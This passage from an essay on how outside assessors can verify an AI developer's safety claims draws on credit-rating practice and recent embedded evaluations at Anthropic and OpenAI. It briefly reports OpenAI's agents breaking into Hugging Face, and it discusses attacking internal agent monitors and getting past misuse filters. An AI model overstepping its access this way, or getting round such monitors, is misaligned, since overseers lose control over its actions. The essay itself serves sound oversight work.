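*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, proposes a reporting system designed for AI, with a standard report form, developer disclosure programmes that accept reports of many kinds of flaw, and a central body to coordinate reports. Coordination matters because a trick that defeats one company's model often works on others. The form includes an estimate of how common the flaw is, which suits a partial failure better than a choice between "affected" and "not affected".

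Bommasani and colleagues also recommended a system for reporting harms that appear after release. California has since adopted a version of this idea in SB 53, which requires the state's emergency services office to provide a way for developers and the public to report critical safety incidents. Such a report could reveal that D's filter had failed, but it would come too late to prevent the incident.

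Reporting flaws earlier depends on researchers being free to test. Longpre and colleagues asked developers to promise not to punish or sue researchers who test in good faith, and Bommasani and colleagues also supported such safe harbours. In January 2026 HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, published a model safe harbour for AI. Companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith testing as authorised and to exempt it from terms of service that would forbid it.

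A safe harbour would let the assessor test D's filter without the risk of losing an account or being sued. It would be little help in checking the claim about the weights, because few companies would let outsiders try to steal them. If D has no safe harbour, the assessor can ask for written permission to test the filter and publish the request and D's answer beside D's claim.

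## How credit rating agencies handle confidential information and disputes

Credit rating agencies rate how likely borrowers are to repay their debts, and borrowers often support their case with figures they won't publish. The agencies also rate some borrowers that never asked for a rating, and argue with them in public. An assessor dealing with Developer D can learn from both practices, and from the problems that arise when borrowers pay for their own ratings.

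### Secret figures behind a public grade

*Role and Function of Credit Rating Agencies in the U.S. Securities Markets* (2002), a statement by Standard & Poor's (S&P) to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, explains how confidential information affects the agency's ratings. Companies commonly give S&P their budgets, forecasts and analyses of possible losses. At least two analysts attend any meeting with a company's managers, and a committee decides the grade. S&P then publishes the grade with a rationale that conveys the consequences of the confidential facts but not the facts themselves. For example, it might say that it expects a company's debt to fall without revealing that the company plans to sell a factory. If a company refuses to supply something S&P asks for, S&P may give it a lower grade or no grade.

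S&P told the SEC that it did not audit companies or verify the information they gave it. S&P Global Ratings (2025), as the agency is now called, still says it accepts no duty to verify information independently. Readers therefore have to trust that the company told the truth and that the rating committee weighed the information sensibly and without regard to fees.

That trust is easier to justify than trust in D's email. Analysts can check much of what a company tells them against its audited accounts, and they will find out within a year or two if it misses its confidential forecasts. Issuers (the bodies that sell bonds) with lower grades have also defaulted more often. Of those that S&P first rated AAA, its top grade, 0.52% had defaulted over 15 years, compared with 6.64% for BBB, 19.52% for BB and 54.38% for CCC.

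These checks can still fail. The main agencies rated the energy company Enron investment grade until four days before it filed for bankruptcy in December 2001. An assessor who let D's confidential claims raise a public grade would be using the agencies' method with far weaker checks.

### The fair-disclosure exemption

Since 2000, the SEC's Regulation FD (Fair Disclosure) has restricted what American listed companies can tell favoured investors. A company that gives important unpublished information to people likely to trade on it, such as fund managers, generally has to publish that information too. The original rule exempted disclosures to rating agencies, as long as the company supplied the information solely to help develop a rating and the agency made its ratings public. All investors would then see the rating, though not the confidential information behind it.

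In 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act ordered the SEC to remove this exemption, and the change took effect on 4 October. Gibson Dunn (2010), a law firm, advised companies that they did not have to change how they dealt with registered agencies, because the rule had never covered those agencies. The rule also still exempted anyone who expressly agreed to keep the information confidential. Standard & Poor's had argued in 2002 that the special exemption only removed doubts about what form such an agreement should take.

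Regulation FD would not normally stop D from briefing an assessor who doesn't invest in D. But if D is a listed company, its lawyers will probably want a written confidentiality agreement, which is another reason to settle terms before D sends anything.

### Ratings that nobody requested

An unsolicited rating is one the borrower did not ask for. S&P added "pi", for public information, to ratings it based on published accounts and other public sources, without in-depth meetings with management. An investor who saw "BBBpi" knew that S&P had done something close to a desk review. S&P also generally left out the plus and minus signs it used to refine its other grades, which was sensible because thinner evidence rarely supports fine distinctions.

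A borrower may cooperate with a rating it never requested, so unsolicited ratings are not always based only on public information. The European Union's (2024) regulation on credit rating agencies therefore requires an agency to do more than label such a rating as unsolicited and mark it in a different colour. The agency must also state whether the borrower took part, and whether it had access to the borrower's accounts, management and other relevant internal documents.

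An AI assessor could adopt these labels almost unchanged. The label for D would read: "Unsolicited. D replied to our draft. We had no access to its staff, systems or internal documents." Readers could then see that the assessment was still a desk review, even though D had replied.

### Why unsolicited ratings are lower

Unsolicited ratings used to be common. From 1998 to 2000, S&P gave them to 323 of the 595 international issuers it rated. Many recipients complained that the ratings were too low. *Are unsolicited credit ratings biased downward?* (Poon, 2003) studied 265 firms in 15 countries over the same period and found that unsolicited ratings were lower, but that the firms that received them were also financially weaker. *Are Unsolicited Credit Ratings Lower?* (Poon and Firth, 2005) found a similar gap in a sample of 1,060 bank ratings.

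A weaker firm should get a lower grade, so the gap alone doesn't show that anyone was treated unfairly. Selection could explain it, because strong borrowers have more reason to pay for a rating. Some could even find out their likely grade first, since Moody's, another large agency, sold unofficial ratings for €75,000 in the early 2000s. *Solicited versus unsolicited ratings* (Gibert, 2020) develops the selection explanation. Agencies might also mark a borrower down out of caution, because they can't see its internal figures, or to push it into buying a rating.

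Later defaults can help distinguish selection from the other two explanations. Suppose public documents leave an agency unsure whether a firm's chance of default is 5% or 15%, with both equally likely. Its best estimate is 10%, but it might cautiously grade the firm as if the chance were 15%. If it graded many such firms this way, about 10% of them would default, compared with 15% of solicited firms with the same grade. If selection were the only cause, the two groups would default equally often.

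Bannier, Behr and Güttler, in *Rating opaque borrowers* (2010), applied this test to borrowers outside the United States from 1996 to 2006. For banks, they found strong evidence that unsolicited ratings were too conservative. Gibert notes that banks with these ratings later had lower default rates. For industrial firms, the study found that excessive caution may have played a role, but it could not rule out selection. It had too little data on insurers to go further.

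Defaults can't show whether an agency was being cautious or applying pressure, because both would make its grades too low. Van Roy (2013) compared banks rated by S&P and Fitch, another agency, and found that unsolicited ratings were lower even after accounting for observable differences between the banks. He attributed this to the agencies' reliance on public information.

The evidence of pressure is more anecdotal. Herbert Haas, a former finance chief of the insurer Hannover Re, recalled a Moody's official saying in 1998 that paying for a rating "could have a positive impact" on the grade. Fulghieri, Strobl and Xia (2010) report this conversation and model why an agency might issue unsolicited ratings. In such a model, an agency can charge more for solicited ratings if borrowers fear a bad unsolicited one. The model makes the accusation plausible, but one conversation recalled by an unhappy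 customer can't show how often agencies applied this pressure.

Some evidence counts against the view that unsolicited ratings are too low. Byoun, Fulkerson and colleagues (2014), in *Are unsolicited ratings biased?*, found that firms' shares did badly over the long run after new unsolicited ratings, but not after new solicited ones. If agencies had rated those firms unfairly low, their shares should not have done badly afterwards. However, share prices test a credit rating less directly than defaults do, and the samples differ.

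Caution seems to best explain the gap for the banks, which are hard to judge from published accounts. Selection may explain much of the gap for other firms. An AI company's safeguards are at least as hard to see from outside as a bank's loans, so an assessor of D could easily make the same mistake as a cautious agency. The assessor could avoid this by publishing a range of estimates instead of grading D on the worst one.

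The gap might also arise partly because solicited ratings are too high, since the borrowers are paying for them.

### When the borrower pays

Standard & Poor's (S&P) relied on subscribers' fees until 1968, when it began charging issuers to cover its rising costs. In its 2002 statement, S&P argued that charging issuers did not corrupt its judgement. It said that no analyst's pay depended directly on fees from a particular company, and that it did business with over 37,000 issuers, so no single fee was worth risking its reputation for.

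This argument fails when a few customers provide much of the business. Before the 2008 financial crisis, a few banks created many of the securities backed by risky American mortgages, and could take them to whichever agency offered the best rating. In 2011, a US Senate investigation found that more than 90% of the AAA ratings given to such securities from 2006 and 2007 had later been downgraded to junk. The agencies' models also badly underestimated how far house prices could fall across the country, so fees were not the only cause.

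The European Union now bars analysts from negotiating fees with the bodies they rate, and forbids agencies from tying analysts' pay to revenue from those bodies. An AI assessor should follow both rules, but these rules protect individual analysts better than they protect the organisation. There are only a few leading AI developers, so an assessor might have just five equally large clients, and would then lose a fifth of its income if one of them left over a bad grade.

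Funding from governments or foundations would reduce this problem, although an assessor not paid by a developer may still want to stay on good terms with it for the sake of access. If developers do pay, they should pay before the work starts and have no right to a refund if they dislike the result.

Another European rule, aimed at borrowers who shop around for ratings, requires an agency to publish the names of those that sought an initial review or preliminary rating, even if they never bought a final one. The rule is in an annex, *Rules on the presentation of credit ratings and rating outlooks*, which the UK kept after it left the EU. A paid AI assessor could likewise publish the name of every developer that began an assessment and then withdrew.

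### S&P's two-trillion-dollar discrepancy

On Friday 5 August 2011, S&P gave the US Treasury an advance copy of a report that lowered the country's credit rating from AAA to AA+. The Tax Policy Center, a research group, later wrote that this happened in the final hours before the downgrade. Treasury officials quickly found that the report overstated future deficits by about $2 trillion over ten years.

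S&P had combined two incompatible sets of figures. The Congressional Budget Office had calculated that the new Budget Control Act would save $2.1 trillion compared with a projection in which certain spending grew with inflation, at around 2.5% a year. S&P subtracted that $2.1 trillion from a projection in which the same spending grew with the economy, at just under 5% a year. Compared with this higher projection, the law would save more than $4 trillion, according to the Treasury's account, which ENEWSPF (2011) republished.

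S&P accepted the correction and revised its projections. It published the revised projections the next day in a press release (Standard & Poor's, 2011), which is the source of the figures below.

| Projected US government debt | Initial assumption | Revised assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $14.7 trillion (81% of GDP) | $14.5 trillion (79% of GDP) |
| 2021 | $22.1 trillion (93% of GDP) | $20.1 trillion (85% of GDP) |

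S&P still announced the downgrade that Friday evening. It explained that its ratings depend mainly on the next three to five years, and the correction made little difference over that period. John Chambers, its head of sovereign ratings, said on CNN that S&P agreed with the Treasury about the baseline, according to the Inquirer's *US lays out argument against S&P downgrade*.

John Bellows, a senior Treasury official, complained that S&P had switched its main rationale for the downgrade from economics to politics. He wrote that the draft had given the rapid rise in debt as a primary reason, and that S&P had removed a prominent discussion of it. The final statement still included the economic reason that the government's budget plan fell short of what would stabilise the debt.

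*Treasury Versus S&P on the Downgrade* (2011), a post on the economist John Taylor's blog Economics One, argued that the dispute was about assumptions, not arithmetic. Choosing a baseline is a matter of judgement, but subtracting savings measured against one baseline from a different baseline is a mistake. The next day, in *More on the S&P Downgrade* (2011), Taylor more usefully suggested that the two sides could publish their assumptions and calculations from before and after the change.

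Showing the Treasury the draft caught a huge mistake within hours, but it did less to persuade anyone that the decision was sound. S&P's explanation was reasonable, since a change of two percentage points in 2015 might well not matter. But readers who hadn't seen the draft couldn't judge how heavily S&P had relied on the wrong figures, and an agency that loses one of its main reasons and keeps its conclusion looks as though it had already made up its mind. The European annex requires agencies to say whether they amended a rating after showing it to the borrower. A duty to explain significant changes, like GAO's, would have given readers more information.

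An assessor can guard against the same suspicion by writing down, before sending out the draft, what would change each grade. If D then published a specific description of its filter, the assessor would have to add the five points set aside for such a description or publicly explain why it had not.

### Jefferson County's bonds

In 1993 the Jefferson County School District in Colorado refinanced some of its debt by selling new bonds. It had used Moody's before, but this time it hired two other agencies and did not pay Moody's or give it current financial information. The bonds went on sale on 20 October and at first sold well. Less than two hours later, Moody's published an article in which it called the outlook for the district's debt "negative", partly because of the state's past underfunding of schools and a new constitutional limit on taxes. A financial news service repeated this within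 minutes.

The district sued Moody's, alleging that orders stopped, several buyers cancelled and it had to offer a higher interest rate, at a net cost of $769,000. It also alleged that Moody's was punishing it for taking its business elsewhere, and that the latest financial information it had sent Moody's was more than a year old. According to Education Week (1996), Moody's said that it already rated some of the district's older debt and owed the holders of that debt an analysis. Walsh (1996) described a federal antitrust investigation, which later ended without action.

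The district lost its appeal in *Jefferson County School District No. R-1 v. Moody's Investor's Services, Inc* (1999). The Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal of the case before trial, so no court decided whether the allegations were true. The district had not disputed the two specific facts in the article, and the judges held that "negative outlook" and "ongoing financial pressures" were too vague to be proved false. The First Amendment therefore protected the article, even if Moody's had published it out of spite. But the judges warned that calling something an opinion would not protect an agency if the opinion had materially false components.

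Vague language helped Moody's in court, but in a review of D it would give D no specific claim to correct. Disclosure is a better form of protection, and the Tenth Circuit also noted that courts had shielded opinions that fully disclosed the facts behind them. The assessor's two findings about D meet this standard if the review lists the documents they are based on. A grade that depends on confidential information is harder to defend this way, because it implies facts that readers can't see.

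### Notice before publication in Europe

Current European rules would have made it harder for Moody's to surprise a borrower in the middle of a sale. Under the annex on presenting ratings, an agency must tell a borrower about a rating or outlook during the borrower's working hours and at least a full working day before publishing it. The agency must also give its main reasons so that the borrower can point out factual errors.

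The European Union (2024) set a longer notice period in its regulation on environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings, which grade companies on matters such as pollution and working conditions. An ESG rating provider must notify a company at least two full working days before first issuing a rating. If the company asks, the provider must also show it the data behind the rating free of charge. ESMA's *Application of two working day notification period* (2025), guidance from the EU's financial markets regulator, confirms that this applies to ratings issued from 2 July 2026. Companies with older ratings get at least one such check when the provider updates or revises them.

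In July 2026, ESMA's *Scope of two working day notification period* (2026) clarified that the two working days cover the notice and the company's request for data, but not its review of the data. The provider can then publish without waiting for comments, so a company that asked for the data on the second afternoon might not have time to read them before its rating appeared.

Credit rating agencies have reason to hurry, because an unpublished rating can move markets and legally counts as inside information. A review of D's safeguards is rarely that urgent, so D can keep its two weeks. But if D is a listed company, the assessor should limit who sees the draft.

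European rules also give rated companies a way to object after publication. Under the ESG regulation, a company can complain about factual errors, the sources of data, how the provider applied its method, or whether the rating fairly represents the company. Staff who helped determine the rating can't investigate the complaint. A credit rating agency that finds an error in its methods or in how it applied them must notify the regulator and the affected borrowers, and publish the error if it affected any ratings.

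A small AI assessor may have no staff who stayed out of the original review, so it could arrange with a similar organisation to hear each other's appeals. During an appeal, the assessor could borrow another practice from S&P Global Ratings, which can place a rating on "CreditWatch" when it needs more information and show whether the rating may go up or down. D's score could carry the note "under review, may rise" while D gathers evidence. The note should have an expiry date, because otherwise D could keep it in place for years by promising documents and not sending them.

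### Defaults and catastrophes

Borrowers default often enough for agencies to learn from mistakes in their ratings. According to S&P, about 358 of every 1,000 issuers first rated B defaulted over 15 years. An agency that had expected 200 defaults would know that its standards for that grade were too lenient. The European Union requires agencies to validate their methods against historical experience.

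Assessors cannot test estimates of catastrophic AI misuse this way. Suppose an assessor wants to know whether each developer's yearly chance of serious misuse is 0.2% or 1%, the figures used earlier for a model with and without a filter. If ten developers operate for ten years at a constant and independent risk, the chance of no serious misuse is about 82% at the lower figure and 37% at the higher one. A decade without serious misuse would therefore favour the lower figure by a factor of only 2.2. An assessor who began with even odds would end up about 69% confident in the lower figure, and by then developers would have replaced the models many times.

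The mortgage ratings are a closer comparison, because the agencies were grading new products with little relevant history. European rules now require an agency to say prominently when historical data are limited. If the available information is too poor for a credible rating, the agency must not issue one. An assessor could apply this rule to D's protection of its weights by keeping the disclosure score at zero but marking actual security as "not rated".

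Assessors can still test their judgement on smaller events. Before an outside team tests D's filter, the assessor could publish a forecast, such as a 70% chance that the team gets past it within ten hours. The assessor could also forecast whether D will report within a year that the filter was off on one of its products. After a few dozen forecasts about different developers, readers could check whether events the assessor called 70% likely happened about 70% of the time. A good record would be a reason to trust the assessor's views on how well safeguards work. It would be a much weaker reason to trust the assessor's estimate of the chance of a catastrophe, which also depends on how many people try to cause one and how capable they are.

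## Checking a safeguard by questions, documents, tests and inspection

To investigate the dispute over Developer D's safeguards, an assessor can ask better questions and, if D cooperates, read its documents, talk to its staff and watch the safeguards run. Nobody can settle the dispute by running a short program, as security researchers often can with a software flaw. The table lists seven checks, roughly in order of the effort they take.

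| Check | D's filter | D's protection of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Specific questions | When did the filter start running on each product? When was it last off? | How many people can copy the weights today? Who approves a new request? |
| Signed statement | The head of safeguards signs a list of the products the filter covers | The head of security signs a definition of "insider" and a count of those with access |
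| Documents read in confidence | Test reports and the record of changes to the filter's settings | The access list, approval records and the last security test |
| An earlier evaluator | Confirms which version it tested, and when | Confirms whether it looked at access to the weights at all |
| Tests of the released model | Harmful requests sent through each public product | Not possible |
| Staff interviews | An engineer who responds when the filter fails | An administrator who grants and removes access |
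| Inspection of live systems | D sends a harmless marked request along each route and shows it reaching the filter | An employee without permission tries to open a dummy file stored like the weights |

The order of the checks can vary. An assessor might test a public filter in an afternoon, while lawyers can spend months on a confidentiality agreement. The more demanding checks also improve the simpler ones, because D will answer a question more carefully if it expects someone to inspect the system later.

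### Questions and signatures

The researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies seldom make safety claims that anyone can cleanly verify or falsify. The assessor therefore has to turn D's claim into one that could be shown false. For example, if the assessor asks whether the filter screened every request from business customers on 1 December, a log or an engineer's account could show that the answer was false.

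It helps to include a question or two that the assessor can already answer, for instance about a product they have tested. If the developer gets one wrong, whoever replied either didn't check or didn't tell the truth, and the assessor should trust the other answers less. Developers sometimes answer detailed questions. When METR reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it got responses to more than two dozen questions about specific passages.

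An attestation, or signed statement, makes a named person responsible for the answer. In the United States, the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 requires the chief executives and finance chiefs of listed companies to certify their financial reports, and those who knowingly certify a false one can go to prison. A letter from D to an assessor carries no such penalty. It helps mainly because a sensible executive will question the engineers before signing, and the engineers may remember an exception nobody had mentioned.

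The statement should therefore explain how the signatory knows. "I read the filter's logs for all five products for the first week of January" is much better evidence than "to the best of my knowledge". The statement should also include a date and a promise to tell the assessor if it stops being true. Even so, a careful signatory can miss a gap like the one on Anthropic's contractor platforms.

### Documents read in confidence

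For its review of Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report, METR received three kinds of nonpublic evidence: existing internal materials, written answers, and interviews with key employees. Existing materials usually deserve the most weight, because staff wrote them before they knew what an assessor would ask. If a D engineer asked last June to exempt a large customer from the filter, that request is better evidence of the filter's coverage than a summary D's policy team writes in January.

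The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes three ways for outsiders to confirm a developer's safety work. They can rerun its tests, review whether the tests measure what they should, or examine whether the evidence supports the developer's conclusion. Rerunning tests takes a lot of time and computing power, and it may require a nearly identical version of the model. A review of methods can't catch mistakes that appear only when someone runs the test. The Forum also acknowledges that documents describe how a safeguard is meant to work rather than how it does work, so an assessor who has read a developer's filter policy still doesn't know whether the filter is on.

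Assessors can improve a test by reading about its methods and results, even if they could not have run it themselves. In 2025 OpenAI trained its open-weight gpt-oss models to be as dangerous as it could make them, to estimate the worst that a malicious user could achieve. Few outsiders had the equipment to repeat this, so OpenAI showed assessors its methods and results over several weeks. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), it changed the final procedure in response to some of the assessors' recommendations and published its reasons for rejecting the rest.

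Private documents can also lead an assessor to disagree with the developer. Anthropic gave METR a private version of its August 2026 risk report and extensive other data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models in mid-July had been low, but said it was plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

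An assessor should settle what it can publish before signing a confidentiality agreement. It should at least be free to say which kinds of documents it read and whether they changed its view.

### Asking an earlier evaluator

If D says that an outside team has already tested its filter, the assessor can ask the team. This takes little effort, but D probably has to give permission. The contract excerpts that OpenAI has published make even the terms of the agreement confidential, so a tester might not be allowed to say what it had agreed to do.

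The assessor can ask D to release the team from confidentiality for five questions:

- Which safeguard did you examine, in which version and on what date?
- Who chose the tests?
- Did D refuse you anything you asked for?
- Did you check the safeguard yourselves or rely on what D told you?
- Is D's description of your work accurate?

None of the answers would help an attacker. If D refuses to permit even these, the assessor should give the earlier test no weight.

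An evaluator who tested D's filter may know nothing about the security of D's weights. D may have an independent report on its general security, since many technology companies commission one and show it to customers in confidence. The assessor should read the report's scope first, because the report may cover customers' data but not the systems that store the weights.

### What a test can show

A tester with only the public product can't easily tell whether the filter or the model's training caused a refusal. A second version of the model with the filter switched off would solve this problem. Suppose 300 harmful requests produce 200 harmful answers without the filter and six with it. The filter then prevented nearly all of the harmful answers. OpenAI has given cybersecurity and biology testers access to its models with and without safeguards, so D could reasonably do the same for a team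 it trusts.

Even if a filter stops every attempt in a test, the result supports only a limited claim. If none of 300 independent attempts gets through, the tester can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such attempts succeed, because a filter that let 1% through would stop 300 in a row only about 5% of the time. Supporting a figure of 0.1% would take about 3,000 attempts with none getting through. Both figures apply only to attempts like the tester's, and someone may later invent a better technique. A test can refute a strong claim much more easily, since one repeatable way past the filter disproves a claim that it stops everything.

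### Interviews and live systems

Staff can tell an assessor about problems that nobody wrote down. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying of employees, "They help you find your blind spots." The article reports that OpenAI's first group of embedded evaluators began with narrower access than the company's chief executive had promised. If an employee not on a pre-approved list contacts evaluators from Apollo Research, a safety testing organisation, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list.

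Such a rule protects secrets, but it also lets the company influence whom the evaluators hear from. At D, the assessor should ask to choose interviewees from a list of job titles and to see at least some of them without a manager present. Separate interviews with the engineer who runs the filter and someone who launches new products would be useful. If the second person can't explain how a new product gets connected to the filter, some products may well not be connected to it.

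Inspection shows more directly which routes the filter covers. D sends the marked request through its public app, the interface for business customers, the copies its staff use and any contractor platforms, and the assessor watches for it in the filter's log. The assessor should choose the routes on the day, so that D can't prepare only the ones it expects. The dummy-file test can show that one unauthorised employee can't get in, but the assessor also needs the access list to find out how many people are authorised.

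Tests and inspection work best together, as the earlier risk calculation shows. Proof that D's filter exists left the expected risk at 0.70%, because the filter had only a 0.7 chance of covering every route that matters and a 0.6 chance of working well. If an inspection raises the chance of full coverage to 0.9, the risk falls to 0.61%. If tests instead raise the chance that the filter works well to 0.9, the risk falls to 0.55%. If both happen, it falls to 0.42%, a larger drop than the two separate reductions combined, because a strong filter is little use on routes it doesn't cover.

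### The four levels of a frontier AI audit

Brundage and colleagues use "audit" only for something more thorough than most of these checks. In an audit as they define it, outsiders rigorously check what a developer claims about safety and security, and also judge its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both parts depend on deep, secure access to nonpublic information. An assessor who has only exchanged letters with D and tested its public app has done useful work but shouldn't call it an audit.

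Their AI Assurance Levels tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | Access and scope | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One system over a few weeks, with considerable reliance on the company's information | Mainly supports conclusions about that system |
| 2 | More nonpublic information and a view of risks across the whole company | Depends less on the company's statements, but may still miss fraud |
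| 3 | The full range of relevant systems and processes, with fewer assumptions taken for granted | Higher, but not yet feasible in January 2026 |
| 4 | Continuous verification designed to detect active deception | Enough to rule out any deception that matters, but not yet feasible in January 2026 |

Brundage and colleagues recommended level 1, which they considered the best existing practice, as a baseline for advanced AI generally, and thought that the leading developers should aim to reach level 2 soon. They also wanted auditors to examine whole companies, because an accurate finding about one component can mislead people about the rest. For example, D's filter might pass every test on the public app while D's staff use an unfiltered copy.

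The levels are most useful for limiting what an assessor can conclude. Even excellent auditors would learn little about the weights from a level 1 audit of D's filter. At level 2 they could examine both the filter and the weights, but D might still fool them if it tried. The assessor should therefore print the level beside the finding, much as rating agencies label ratings based on public information.

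### Embedded assessments

Evaluators who work inside the company can use most of the checks at once. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) propose giving them access comparable to that of the developer's own risk assessors or senior alignment researchers. They distinguish three kinds of access: infrastructure (live systems such as monitors, training environments and internal models), staff (including interviews, demonstrations, meetings and messaging channels) and documents (test results, logs and incident reports).

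Each kind of evidence can mislead an evaluator who relies on it alone. A policy shows what the developer intended, an engineer may describe an arrangement that has since changed, and a live system shows what happens now but not why. Suppose D's policy allows 12 people to reach the weights, the administrator estimates that 20 can, and the system lists 60 accounts with access. An evaluator who saw only the policy would report 12. Comparing all three would also show that D does not know how exposed its weights are, which is probably the more serious finding.

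Charnock and colleagues want a developer to give evaluators any further information they request unless it has a specific reason to refuse, which it should explain. They recommend starting with the risks from developers' own use of AI, by assessing how companies monitor and restrict their internal AI agents and whether the models are aligned. They list protection of the weights as a possible later subject but don't work out how to assess it. An embedded evaluator at D would therefore have more precedent to draw on when checking the monitoring of D's staff copies than when checking the protections against theft by insiders.

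Banks and nuclear plants have hosted inspectors for decades. The European Central Bank's on-site teams, for example, receive lockable offices and read-only access to the relevant systems. Those inspectors have legal powers, whereas the first AI evaluators entered by invitation.

### The first two pilots

In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. Charnock and colleagues call this the first embedded assessment of an advanced AI developer.

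The second took place at OpenAI in July and August, after the company's agents had broken into Hugging Face. METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, planned to spend two days on site but stayed for six. They had about 1,300 records of agents' work and 1.2 million message board entries to examine. They asked how OpenAI had put the data together and requested a more complete set of records because the first had gaps. But they could not question the model involved or access the relevant infrastructure data directly, and they had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable.

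Inspection found weaknesses that the developer had not known about. This is the best argument for doing more than asking questions and collecting signed statements, because even an honest company can report only the problems it knows about.

Neither pilot shows that D's kind of claim is easy to check. The first covered part of one safeguard, and the second investigated a single incident. Neither dealt with the theft of model weights or a filter for biological weapons. According to METR's list of its work, METR and Redwood have since returned to OpenAI for a longer exercise, in which one person from each spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring.

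### Anthropic's terms in October 2026

Anthropic turned the pilot into a continuing arrangement. On 15 October 2026, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had started to give a METR team employee-like access. It said it wanted to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. It could not publish everything, because some information would help malicious actors and some was commercially sensitive. The company also named SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators.

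The six members of the METR team have company hardware, a place to work, and almost the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Anthropic can't veto publication of their risk analysis. It can require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's conditions for evaluators include expertise in how tests go wrong and no equity in the company they evaluate.

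OpenAI's terms, announced a month later, are more restrictive. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes them in unusual detail. Staff from Transluce, a non-profit research lab, have six weeks on site from early December to review selected tests of how OpenAI's models behave. They can request more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce describes the arrangement as "not comparable" to employee-like access, but it will publish what it requested, what OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions. An assessor negotiating with D should ask for that right even if everything else is limited, because it shows readers what the assessor could not examine.

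Under another of OpenAI's terms, Apollo Research can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to Apollo's announcement, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so. The rule guards against publishing one employee's mistake as fact, but it also gives OpenAI a say over any finding that rests on staff testimony alone, such as an engineer's account of pressure to ignore a warning.

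Close access does not guarantee a clear answer either. METR investigated how much Anthropic's models may be speeding up the company's own research. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides remained significantly uncertain. Whether D's filter exists is a simpler question, but it may be just as hard to agree on whether the filter works well enough.

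### Cost and leaks

Embedded assessment is expensive. The AI-assisted analysis during the six days at OpenAI cost about $400,000 in computing credits alone. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). There are also few qualified evaluators, and Charnock and colleagues warn that organisations may have to take staff away from research and pre-release testing. A small assessor of D can't afford this, and most disputes don't justify it. If D's filter is off on a product, one specific question sent by email might reveal it.

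Developers worry more about leaks. An evaluator inside D might overhear plans for a new model or learn how its engineers solve problems, and could later work for a competitor. Hackers also target evaluators. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that METR used to run public models, and in May others probed its systems but failed to reach internal data. METR (2026) believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near-misses.

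These incidents are a reason to bring evaluators on site. If evaluators read confidential material only on the developer's own machines, a break-in at their office exposes much less. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only some of the audit team. A waiting period can address the risk of evaluators moving to a rival. Certain senior American bank examiners, for example, face a one-year restriction on working for a bank they supervised. D's own employees may be free to join a rival immediately, so they could be a greater risk than an evaluator under such a restriction.

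Courts can also order the disclosure of confidential material. A US federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. Charnock and colleagues see a similar risk for evaluators' records, so D's lawyers have reason to worry. The agreement can require the evaluator to warn D of any legal demand and to ask the court to keep the material confidential, but the court may refuse.

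### Dependence on the host

An evaluator who works in D's building, on D's computers and with D's permission may become reluctant to criticise D. The blogger SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too close to the company, that it has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees.

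Developers can revoke METR's access, as they can in any voluntary arrangement, but that doesn't mean METR can't be a meaningful check. Its work at Anthropic found problems the company had missed, and in November it publicly disagreed with the company about the early warning threshold. But it agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, so these episodes don't show what would happen if METR concluded that a model was too dangerous to use.

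Payment adds to the problem. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture but considers pooled or government funding better. Transluce takes no money from OpenAI for its pilot, but OpenAI supplies the computing power and equipment and must approve the staff.

One proposed protection for developers, the exit clause, would make this dependence worse. Charnock and colleagues mention that such clauses could let a developer withdraw before the evaluators publish. If D could do that, readers would learn only of the inspections it passed. An assessor who accepts such a clause should insist on the right to publish the fact that the developer withdrew.

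### When a finding expires

A safeguard can change the day after an inspection. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and propose that every finding come with the conditions under which it holds and lapse when those conditions are no longer met. They would review things that change slowly, such as governance, periodically and monitor settings that change quickly automatically. Charnock and colleagues favour continuous assessment for the same reason, and would rely on periodic reviews only until continuous assessment is feasible.

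The finding about D's filter could lapse when D replaces the model, adds a product or changes which requests the filter screens. The finding about the weights could lapse when D moves them to another storage system or changes who can approve access. D should have to report these changes, but the assessor should also set an expiry date, perhaps six months away, in case D forgets. After that date, the review should describe the finding as a past observation, such as "In February we saw the filter running on all five products."

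### If Developer D refuses access

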